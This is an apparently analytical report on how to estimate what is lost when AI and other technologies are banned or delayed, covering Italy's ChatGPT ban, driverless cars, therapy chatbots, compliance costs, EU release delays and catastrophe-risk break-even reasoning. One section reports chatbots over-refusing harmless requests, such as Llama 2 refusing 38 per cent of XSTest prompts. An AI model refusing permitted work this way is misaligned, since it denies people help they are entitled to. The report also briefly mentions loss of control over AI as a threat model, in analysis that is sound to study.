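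Many Italians evaded the block on ChatGPT. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google's index of searches for virtual private networks (VPNs) rose by 52 percentage points on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, which hide a connection to the anonymous Tor network, rose by about 9 per cent over the week. Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out the influence of VPNs by looking only at the first week, when they expected few people to have one. This check is weak because searches for VPNs jumped that same week. Because of evasion, the studies understate ChatGPT's value to programmers, but evasion does not bias their estimates of the loss caused by this particular ban.

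The papers also disagree about substitutes. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote in 2024 that Italians could still use Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, but Bonabi and colleagues show that neither had launched in the EU. Programmers did have GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology.

Share prices suggest a much larger loss. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines Italian companies whose work overlapped most with what ChatGPT could do. During the ban, their shares fell about 9 per cent behind those of less exposed companies, after comparison with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. But if a company is worth 15 years of profits, losing a month's profit should lower its value by only about 0.6 per cent. Investors probably feared something more lasting, such as further limits on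 AI, which would also explain why the shares did not rebound in the two months after the ban. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly, so competitors may have gained some of what the exposed companies lost. Multiplying 9 per cent by the value of the exposed companies would therefore exaggerate the loss to Italy.

The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on financial analysts. Analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same company, and forecasts became less accurate. This comparison is more convincing than the one between share prices, because bad news about a company would affect both groups of analysts. It shows that the ban hindered some skilled work, but there is no obvious way to put a price on the missing forecasts.

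None of these studies estimates the value of what the ban achieved. OpenAI offered its new privacy rights to people across Europe, so Italians bore the burden of a change that also benefited others. The courts also haven't settled how serious the original problem was. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled a later order by the Italian authority against OpenAI, but according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the court ruled on jurisdiction and did not decide whether the company had broken the law.

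### Driverless cars: RAND's forecast

The Italian studies measure a loss after it happened, whereas researchers studying driverless cars tried to forecast one. In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a model by its researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. The model estimates yearly road deaths from how far people and computers drive and how safe each is. Kalra and Groves created 500 scenarios by varying how quickly the public adopts driverless cars, how quickly the cars improve and how much safer human driving becomes.

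In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. They become about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and account for 80 per cent of miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In another scenario, regulators insist on near perfection and sales begin in 2040. People then adopt the cars faster, reaching 80 per cent of miles in 30 years, but the total saved by 2070 is 580,000, which is 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios.

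The result depends heavily on the assumption that cars learn from driving on public roads, so that delaying their introduction also delays their improvement. It also reflects a 20-year delay, and dividing 520,000 by 20 would not give the cost of waiting one year. Kalra herself warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the best policy probably lay between the two scenarios. (Her husband was co-founder and president of a driverless-vehicle company, which RAND disclosed, adding that he had no influence on the work.)

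In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors later gave up the business. But the backlash did not stop the industry. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, kept operating and expanded.

The driverless cars that reached the public are much safer than those in RAND's early scenario, but there are far fewer of them. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death. Waymo's fleet drives about 200 million miles a year, while Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion. At the US average of about 1.2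 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. RAND's forecast of hundreds of thousands of lives saved depends on driverless cars becoming common, which is still far off.

Waymo's record also complicates the choice between launching early and waiting. The company reached a high standard without widespread sales of mediocre cars, but nobody could have confirmed that standard without letting the cars onto the roads. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles in the areas where Waymo operates. A fleet would therefore need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was safer than human drivers. Doing the same for deaths would take about 250 million miles.

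### What a one-year ban in Los Angeles would cost

Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of what a city would lose by banning its cars for a year. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles up to the end of March 2026, so it drove about 50 million in the following three months. Los Angeles accounts for a quarter of all its miles, which suggests about 50 million miles a year there at the current pace. Waymo's cars in the city have 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.49 for human drivers. If people drove all 50 million miles instead, there would be about 80 more injury crashes in the year:

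(2.49 − 0.86) × 50 ≈ 82

The rate of serious-injury crashes is 0.15 per million miles for human drivers and zero for Waymo, which gives seven or eight more of these crashes with human drivers. Other assumptions change these numbers considerably.

| Ban for one year | Extra injury crashes | Of which serious |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, people drive every mile instead | 80 | 7 or 8 |
| The same, without Waymo's correction for crashes people don't report | 40 | 7 or 8 |
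| Los Angeles, people drive only half the miles | 20 | 4 |
| Los Angeles, Waymo would have doubled its mileage | 160 | 15 |
| San Francisco, 60 million miles, people drive every mile | 360 | 22 |

A reasonable range for Los Angeles is therefore 20 to 160 extra injury crashes, including about four to 15 serious ones. The expected number of extra deaths would be less than one. The increase would be larger in San Francisco because human drivers there have far more injury crashes per mile.

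The third row matters because some passengers would take a bus or stay at home. A ban would also prevent Waymo's own crashes, so it would reduce injury crashes overall if people drove less than about 35 per cent of the miles Waymo would have driven (0.86 ÷ 2.49). People who stayed at home would lose the trip but would be no less safe.

Waymo collects and publishes these figures, and it clearly benefits if they are good. Outsiders can check them more easily than most company data, because federal rules require Waymo to report crashes and it publishes a list that can be matched to the government's records. The comparison with human drivers is less certain. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police, a national estimate that may not fit Los Angeles. A ban would also send many passengers to professional taxi and ride-hailing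 drivers, who may be safer or more dangerous than average. Luck may partly explain why there were no serious crashes in 67 million miles. The true rate could be as high as about 0.055 per million miles, which would cut the central estimate from seven or eight serious crashes to about five.

### Therapy chatbots

In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides the therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists can use AI for administrative work but can't let it make treatment decisions or talk to clients as a therapist. Nevada passed a similar ban the same year. Utah instead required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricted what companies could do with users' data.

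There is some evidence that people lose a useful treatment under such bans. In a 2025 trial, researchers at Dartmouth College gave 106 adults access to Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, and put 104 others on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms among the users with depression had fallen by an average of 51 per cent, significantly more than among those on the waiting list. But the trial compared the chatbot with no new treatment, whereas someone in Illinois could see a therapist, take medication or talk to ChatGPT. Staff also watched the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed to be at risk, which the makers of a cheap commercial product might not do.

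The harms are real but hard to count. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew Tessa, a chatbot that had performed well in an earlier trial, after it gave users advice on losing weight. A trial of one version of a chatbot may not reliably predict how the next will behave. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide, which the company denies. The Illinois law seems to exempt general chatbots like ChatGPT as long as nobody offers them as therapy, so the ban could push people from a specialised tool to a general one that is less safe for them.

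A calculation shows why it is uncertain whether a ban on therapy chatbots loses or saves healthy life-years overall. Suppose 100,000 people in Illinois would have used a therapy chatbot, and each would have gained 0.05 healthy life-years, equivalent to moving from 0.6 to 0.7 of full health for six months. If four in five get the same improvement some other way, the ban loses 1,000 healthy life-years. If each suicide takes away 40 healthy life-years, 25 additional suicides among the 100,000 users, a risk of one in 4,000, would cancel out those 1,000 life-years. A trial that gives a chatbot to 106 people can't rule out a risk of one in 35, even if nobody dies. It also can't show whether the chatbot prevents suicides, and if it prevented 25, the loss from the ban would double.

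Researchers could learn more by comparing emergency visits for self-harm in Illinois with those in neighbouring states before and after the ban. They would first have to check that the law changed what people used, because payment rules might have kept therapy chatbots rare anyway.

### Compliance estimates for state AI laws

General AI laws cover so many uses that no trial could measure everything they prevent. Most published estimates count paperwork instead.

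The most detailed estimates come from economists who assessed California's draft privacy rules for the state, which had an interest in showing that businesses could afford them. One rule required companies to assess the risks of handling sensitive personal information. The economists expected each assessment to take 120 hours at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. Another rule covered software that makes significant decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a loan or a job. Companies would have to tell people about the software in advance and let them opt out. The economists expected this to take 240 to 360 hours of programming, or about $22,000 to $33,000 per business.

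The estimated first-year costs were $207 million for risk assessments and $835 million for automated decisions. The assessment's overall figure of $3.4 billion is larger mainly because it includes $2 billion for cybersecurity audits, which are not AI rules. After the first year, the economists expected costs to fall to between 15 and 30 per cent of the initial level. Over ten years, at a discount rate of 2 per cent, the total would be about $460 million to $710 million for risk assessments and $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion for automated decisions. Totals ten times as high have circulated online, but they do not follow from the official inputs. The regulator narrowed the rules before adopting them in 2025, so the official estimates are for a stricter version than the one adopted.

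The hours are mostly guesses based on conversations with industry. A small company might have to hire a consultant at $148 an hour, which would raise the cost of a risk assessment to $17,760. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office found one official estimate of paperwork that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

Better estimates of the hours spent on compliance would still leave out the forgone benefit. If a rule leads a lender to stop using a program that approves good borrowers whom its staff would reject, those borrowers lose their loans, and the compliance hours don't include that loss. If the program was unfairly rejecting people, the rule helps them, and the hours don't include that benefit either. The California economists put the compliance costs into a model of the state's economy, but the model can't show which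 useful decisions or products the rules would prevent, because it starts from paperwork.

Colorado's 2024 AI law has requirements similar to California's, so California's figures are a rough guide to what Colorado's paperwork would cost. If the two requirements together cost each business about $29,000 to $40,000 in the first year, 1,000 affected businesses would spend $29 million to $40 million. *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (Levine, 2025), published by the Cato Institute, criticises the Colorado law but does not estimate its cost. It cites the governor's worries and a letter from local companies, which have a financial stake. Levine works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Cato campaigns for lighter regulation.

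Levine cites forecasts that AI could raise global output by 2 to 10 per cent within a few years. Colorado's economy produces about $550 billion a year, so the same percentages would mean $11 billion to $55 billion a year there. The forgone benefit is the part of that gain the law would block. If it blocked 1 per cent of the lower figure, Colorado would lose $110 million a year, and if it blocked 10 per cent of the higher one, $5.5 billion. Both sums are far larger than the illustrative paperwork bill, but the second is 50 times the first. Levine offers no evidence on what share the law would block.

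The paper's other evidence is that the seven largest American technology companies are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU. Levine blames precautionary regulation for much of the difference. But Apple, Microsoft and Google were far ahead of European rivals long before the EU had an AI law or the GDPR. Differences in investment, language and home market size could explain much of the gap, and Levine does not separate their effects from those of regulation.

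When the EU's AI law was still a proposal, Mueller estimated its cost in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules. The headline figure comes to about €14 a year for each person in the EU. Mueller also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 per cent. That is closer to a foregone benefit but not the same, because investors who avoid AI can put the money into something else. The loss is the difference between what the two investments would have achieved.

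### What companies report about delays

For a survey by ACT (The App Association), a trade group for app developers, the research firm TechnoMetrica questioned more than 1,000 small technology companies in the EU, Britain and the United States. Nearly 60 per cent of European developers said regulation had delayed a launch, and more than a third said they had removed or downgraded features to comply. ACT estimates that delays cost each European company R$584,000 to R$2.0 million a year (very roughly $110,000 to $370,000). It gave the figures in Brazilian reais because it was addressing a Brazilian audience.

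ACT lobbies against the kind of rules it asked companies about. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half of ACT's funding came from Apple. Apple has fought the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law that ACT blames for holding back AI. The companies may have answered honestly, but an owner whose product is late has an incentive to blame the government instead of the company's programmers.

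Jones (2025), in *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, reports that 44 per cent of small US companies also said regulation had delayed their products. The European figure of 60 per cent is therefore only about 16 percentage points above the US baseline. Even that difference is hard to attribute to the EU's AI Act. The survey combines EU companies with British ones, which the Act covers only when they serve the EU market, and most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems had not taken effect when ACT published the results in October 2025.

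Adoption differs by a similar amount. About 50 per cent of the European companies actively used AI, compared with nearly 65 per cent of the American ones. ACT calls regulation the likely main cause. In ACT's *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, 76 per cent of respondents said regulation affected adoption at least moderately, but only about 17 per cent said it significantly hindered or completely blocked adoption. The smaller figure is more relevant because a rule can affect how a company adopts AI without stopping it.

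### Late releases in the EU

Six in ten of the European companies told ACT that they got late access to the most advanced AI models. Launch dates for some well-known consumer products show that such delays happen.

| Product | First major release | EU release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
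| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |

These are famous cases, so they don't show how late a typical product is or how many never arrive. The AI Act also wasn't the usual reason for the delays. Google and Meta faced questions from Ireland's privacy regulator, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act. A company may also launch late because it hasn't translated the product or wants to test it in a smaller market first. Researchers could separate these reasons by checking whether the same product was also late in Norway or Switzerland. Norway applies the GDPR, but not all of the EU's other digital laws have applied there at the same time as in the EU. Switzerland is subject to neither the GDPR nor those other laws.

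The loss from a late chatbot is probably modest when people can use another one. If 10 million Europeans would have valued Claude at an average of $5 a month more than what they had, the ten-month delay cost them $500 million. The estimate would be $9.8 billion if Claude were valued as though they had no other chatbot, using the 2025 average of $98 a month from the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The smaller figure is more realistic, although it would be too low if a delayed model could do something that no available model could.

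### Refusing harmless requests

Even where a chatbot is available, it may refuse a harmless request because the request resembles a dangerous one. Researchers call this over-refusal. A test called XSTest contains 250 such requests, including how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). In its developers' 2023 tests, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of them outright. Newer models are much better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, so that figure doesn't show how often people are refused now.

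XSTest deliberately uses questions that models are likely to handle badly, and most everyday requests look nothing like them, so a refusal rate on XSTest does not estimate the benefits lost to refusals. To estimate those, companies would need to sample ordinary conversations, have people judge which refusals were mistakes, and find out what the users did next.

Suppose a service receives 100 million harmless requests a day and mistakenly refuses one in 1,000, or 100,000 requests. If 90,000 of the refused users find the answer elsewhere in two minutes, they lose a total of 3,000 hours, worth $60,000 at $20 an hour. The other 10,000 give up. If most of them wanted a joke or a recipe, the total loss is small, but if ten wanted to know whether a child had swallowed a dangerous dose of medicine, those ten refusals could matter more than all the rest.

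## Waiting as insurance: delay when the feared harm is a catastrophe

The main argument for slowing the most advanced AI is that people could lose control of AI systems, or use them as weapons, and a large share of humanity could die. This has never happened, so unlike car crashes and mistaken refusals, it can't be counted. A delay then works like insurance, because people give up some benefits for a smaller chance of disaster.

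Most of the methods that suit medical software or driverless cars fail here. Researchers can't compare places with and without a global catastrophe, and afterwards there might be nobody left to correct the mistake. Money values also stop making sense, so it is more useful to compare the lives a delay could save with the lives that could be lost by waiting. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. The certain death of 8 billion people would come to $80 quadrillion, or almost 700 years of the world's output.

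### The break-even probability

A delay is worthwhile if it saves more lives, on average, than people lose by waiting:

reduction in the chance of catastrophe × deaths in a catastrophe > deaths that earlier AI would have averted

Dividing both sides by the deaths in a catastrophe gives the break-even probability, the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the delay. Suppose advanced AI would avert 3 million of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. The break-even probability for a one-year delay is then 3 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.04 per cent. If AI would avert all 60 million deaths, it is 0.75 per cent. That is an upper limit, because even a cure for everything would need trials and factories before it reached everyone.

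These figures are reductions in the total risk, in percentage points, so a year's delay passes the easier test if it cuts the risk from 5 per cent to 4.96 per cent. People who disagree about the total risk can still agree about a delay if they expect it to remove the same number of points. The total matters mainly when it is tiny, since no delay can take 0.04 points off a 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe.

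Nobody can measure a change of 0.04 percentage points in the chance of something that has never happened. An estimate also has to include the ways a delay could increase the risk. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, work might move to less careful developers or to the military, or computing power might accumulate during the pause and cause explosive progress afterwards. Suppose a one-year delay has an 80 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 1 point and a 20 per cent chance of raising it by 3 points. The expected reduction is 0.2 points, which would justify the delay if AI would avert 3 million deaths a year but not if it would avert 60 million.

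### Life-years and future generations

Counting life-years can lower the break-even probability. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, so they would lose 320 billion life-years in a catastrophe. If the 3 million people whom AI would save each year are mostly old and would gain ten years each, a one-year delay loses 30 million life-years, and the break-even probability is about 0.01 per cent.

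The calculation changes if AI could end ageing. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives an average of 1,400 more years of life. If the only choices are to launch it now or never, launching raises average life expectancy whenever (1 − risk of catastrophe) × 1,400 is more than 40, the average number of years people would otherwise have left. People who wanted only to live as long as possible would therefore accept a risk of up to 97 per cent. This limit is high mostly because the assumed gain is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

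Bostrom also calculates how long to wait before launching. In this model, safety research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year while people continue to die of other causes. The table gives the best delay if that proportion is a tenth.

| What the calculation includes | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every life-year counts equally | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
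| A 3% annual discount rate | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good afterwards | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| All of that, and extra years worth less in a longer life | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Faster research usually shortens the best delay, because the risk soon becomes small. Launching early is often best when research is very slow too, since waiting barely reduces the risk.

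These delays are too short because Bostrom assumes, for simplicity, that everyone has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years of life. The real rate is about 0.75 per cent, because most people alive are young and most deaths occur in old age. With that rate in the same formula, the best delay in the first row, where the initial risk is 20 per cent, rises from eight months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because today's population would die faster as it aged, but a short delay would clearly lead to fewer deaths than the model implies.

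The calculations also cover only people alive today, and Bostrom leaves future generations to later work. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one critic complained that this choice settles the answer before the modelling starts. Others pointed out that living people care about their children and about humanity's survival, which a count of their own life-years leaves out. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think counting only living people is the right view overall, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. He also argued that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on the distant future.

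Counting future people can change the result greatly. If a catastrophe would also prevent 100 billion future lives, a delay that leads to 60 million deaths breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.06 percentage points, instead of 0.75. The further ahead people look, the less ordinary deaths during the delay matter, and the main danger of waiting becomes extinction from some other cause. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares only that danger with the danger of launching AGI too early. In Bostrom's summary of the result, the best time to launch is when the yearly improvement in safety has fallen to the yearly risk from other causes. If that other risk were 0.1 per cent a year, developers should keep waiting as long as another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch by more than 0.1 per cent. Even so, Binder was surprised at how easily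 a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

### Economic growth against extinction

AI may also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks what risk of extinction they would accept in return. Stanford's business school, where Jones works, describes a version with a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year that AI runs. Over 40 years the risk of extinction would reach about one in three, while growth of 10 per cent a year would raise consumption roughly 50-fold. People would take this gamble if every doubling of their income gave them the same extra satisfaction.

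That answer depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. In a 2025 presentation, Jones put the acceptable risk at 2 per cent or less for people who are somewhat more averse to risk. A fourth television adds little to a comfortable life, so they would not risk much to get it. But if AI also halved death rates, even these people would accept a risk of about 25 per cent, because dying of cancer is as bad for them as being killed by AI. How much risk people in rich countries should accept therefore depends far more on the estimate of lost health than on the estimate of lost economic output.

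Jones also works out how much to spend on making AI safer. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output to counter a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent, according to an earlier version of Jones's spending paper. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1 per cent of output a year to reduce that risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. Klement reports in *Preventing the Terminator scenario* that the figure reaches 29.5 per cent when the lives of children and grandchildren are counted.

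These amounts are limits on what is worth giving up to reduce the risk, and delay is only one way to reduce it. Funding safety research might reduce the risk by as much without holding back any treatments, so advocates of delay should compare delay with the alternative that sacrifices the least, as well as with doing nothing.

### Choosing without probabilities

Some people think the chance of an AI catastrophe is too uncertain for any of these calculations. The maximin rule needs no probabilities. It selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of launching is extinction and the worst result of waiting is another year of ordinary deaths, maximin favours waiting.

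The philosopher John Rawls thought this rule made sense only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could not accept some of the possible outcomes of the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a limited form of the precautionary principle for realistic threats. Advanced AI arguably meets the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because someone dying of cancer cares a great deal about a possible cure.

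The economist John Harsanyi objected that maximin leads to absurd choices in ordinary life. A New Yorker offered a much better job in Chicago would have to turn it down if taking it meant flying, because the plane might crash. The choice under maximin is also the same whether the chance of disaster is one in ten or one in a trillion, and it would be the same again every year, so the wait might never end.

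Waiting could also end in catastrophe, for instance if an engineered pandemic strikes that better AI would have stopped, or if a reckless government builds the technology first. If extinction is the worst outcome of both waiting and proceeding, maximin can't choose between them. Considering only realistic disasters helps, but deciding which disasters are realistic requires judging probabilities, which maximin was supposed to avoid.

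### The value of keeping a choice open

A delay is worth more if people learn something from it. Suppose an AI system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and producing a benefit of 100, and a 10 per cent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 1,000. Launching it now has an expected value of −10 (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000), so it would be better never to launch it. But if a year of testing would show whether the system is safe, and the delay reduces the benefit to 95, waiting has an expected value of 85.5 (0.9 × 95). Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value", and here it comes entirely from being able to cancel the launch. If the tests reveal nothing, or the company would launch regardless of the results, waiting has no option value.

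Real tests would be less informative. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80 per cent risk would fail four tests in five, so developers would soon notice the problem, but they could rarely tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The best plan in this model is to let the test results determine the launch date, launching early if the system keeps passing and continuing to work on it if it keeps failing.

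Waiting to regulate has option value too. A government that waits can write a better rule once it understands the technology, and a rule it adopts early may be hard to repeal. Bostrom warns that a brief pause could harden into a permanent ban, and that people who sit through a pointless early pause may refuse a useful one later. However, *Radical Optionality* points out that putting off regulation is also risky. By the time a government acts, a company may have published a dangerous model that anyone can copy.

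Whether to delay a release or delay a restriction therefore depends on which is harder to reverse. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers, so a government can often safely watch what happens before restricting it. Waiting is more valuable before publishing a model for download, because nobody can recall it once thousands of people have copies.

### Models of how fast to go

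Economists disagree about how fast society should adopt a new technology partly because they make different assumptions about how people learn. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns about the dangers as time passes and that some industries could not go back to older tools after a disaster. They find that adoption should start slowly and speed up if no disaster occurs. They also find that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the possible damage grows with its productivity.

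Gans argues for speed because regulators learn from use. His argument is strongest when adoption is easy to reverse, so it is more convincing for hospital software than for a system that might escape control. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles find that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing is enough by itself to make developers act in society's interest. When tests are cheap, combining them with liability for harm comes close to the ideal. But liability is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue.

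In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may ignore harm to others or take an outsized share of the gains. The regulator caps the scale in each period and adjusts future caps as evidence arrives. They prove that this speed limit gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows or wants. A company that stays below the cap does so because it has bad news or wants to keep its options open, and society benefits from that caution. Among policies with this guarantee, a speed limit is the only one that a regulator would always have reason to stick to later.

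This is a kind of maximin that avoids the problem of endless waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume the worst about the company's knowledge and motives but still use probabilities for whether the technology is dangerous. Their proof doesn't give the right speed for AI, and it covers only one company, so it leaves out races between companies.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three companies, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months in the model. A common rule on how much computing power the companies put into research would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 4.1 per cent. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way and much of the benefit disappears. Full openness would also slow the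 race in the model, because a company that publishes every finding immediately can't get ahead, but real publications come late and reach foreign rivals.

The common rule in this model maximises the companies' joint payoff and leaves out what their customers lose. A rough estimate of that loss assumes that AI would avert every death as soon as it arrived. About 255 million people would then die during 51 more months of waiting, and the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it cut the chance of catastrophe by 3.2 percentage points. In Gan's model the delay cuts it by 71 points, more than 20 times as much. The delay therefore looks worthwhile unless the danger is far smaller than in the model, which it may be. The 75 per cent figure is a judgement from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents it as the upper end of a range that starts at 25 per cent.

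*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a way to judge one extra month of delay. Research during that month makes all later development safer, but existing systems remain dangerous meanwhile. Suppose later development carries a 20 per cent risk and a month of research would remove 8 per cent of it, or 1.6 percentage points. The delay then reduces total risk if existing systems add less than 1.6 points during the month. To justify the delay, the net reduction must also exceed the break-even probability for a month.

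### Claude Mythos Preview: whom a restriction delays

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability. The company started a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software first. About two months later it gave everyone access to Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

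*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines when such a head start is useful. Withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get something similar. A foreign intelligence service might steal a model or train its own, while volunteers who maintain free software probably can't do either. In Commey's starting assumptions, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43 years. After a year of restriction, 61 per cent of these attackers would have found one, compared with 50 per cent of the defenders.

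A restriction can still be worthwhile in that case. Petty criminals have few other ways to get the ability, so a public release gives them almost all of it at once. Commey compares four policies, from tightly controlled access to nearly unrestricted publication, and each is best under some assumptions.

Giving defenders early access works only if they install protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose a defender needs six months on average and attackers need the 1.05 years that Commey assumes. The defender then has about a one-in-four chance of finishing in time with a two-month head start, and a 64 per cent chance with a one-year head start.

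The record of Project Glasswing suggests that repairs were the slow part. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports a count by the security firm VulnCheck, in which Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 that the company had reported to the software's maintainers. The ledger may be missing some fixes, but the share it lists, about 4 per cent, is very low. A longer head start would have helped these defenders only if they had also had enough people to write and install the fixes.

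Defenders outside the programme lost about two months in which they could have checked their own software with the model. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. These defenders mainly needed help finding flaws, so their loss may have been modest. Attackers would have gained more from the model's ability to exploit flaws, which favours the restriction, though nobody knows how many attacks it prevented.

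### The pacing proposals

By autumn 2026 the leading companies were discussing delays to AI development itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for the industry to slow down. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Today's models are far more informative, and Amodei argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

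Bostrom makes a similar point about timing but draws a different conclusion. He thinks safety research will advance fastest once developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that stage and pausing there for some months or a few years. Amodei wants to slow down before that stage, partly because AI is already speeding up the development of its successors.

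In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law to limit how quickly companies can use new AI models to improve future ones. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the relevant passages. Companies would have to wait for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model this way, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will meanwhile try a voluntary wait of 14 days. Customers could still use a model during either period, so they would lose out only later, when the next models arrived more slowly.

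Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. The company has also paused general releases of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants the law to block models that pass certain capability levels without corresponding improvements in safety.

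OpenAI has proposed limits on capability instead of waiting periods. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes a plan for companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. OpenAI suggests measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure leaves out much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The benefits lost to such a limit are hard to forecast, because they depend on how long companies take to show that their safeguards are adequate. A limit on general ability would also hold back medical research unless the rules made an exception for it.

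Anthropic's delays are easier to assess because Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled how much later very capable AI would arrive under each. The table gives the break-even probability for each delay and, for comparison, for a ten-year slowdown, assuming that AI averts deaths at the full rate as soon as it arrives.

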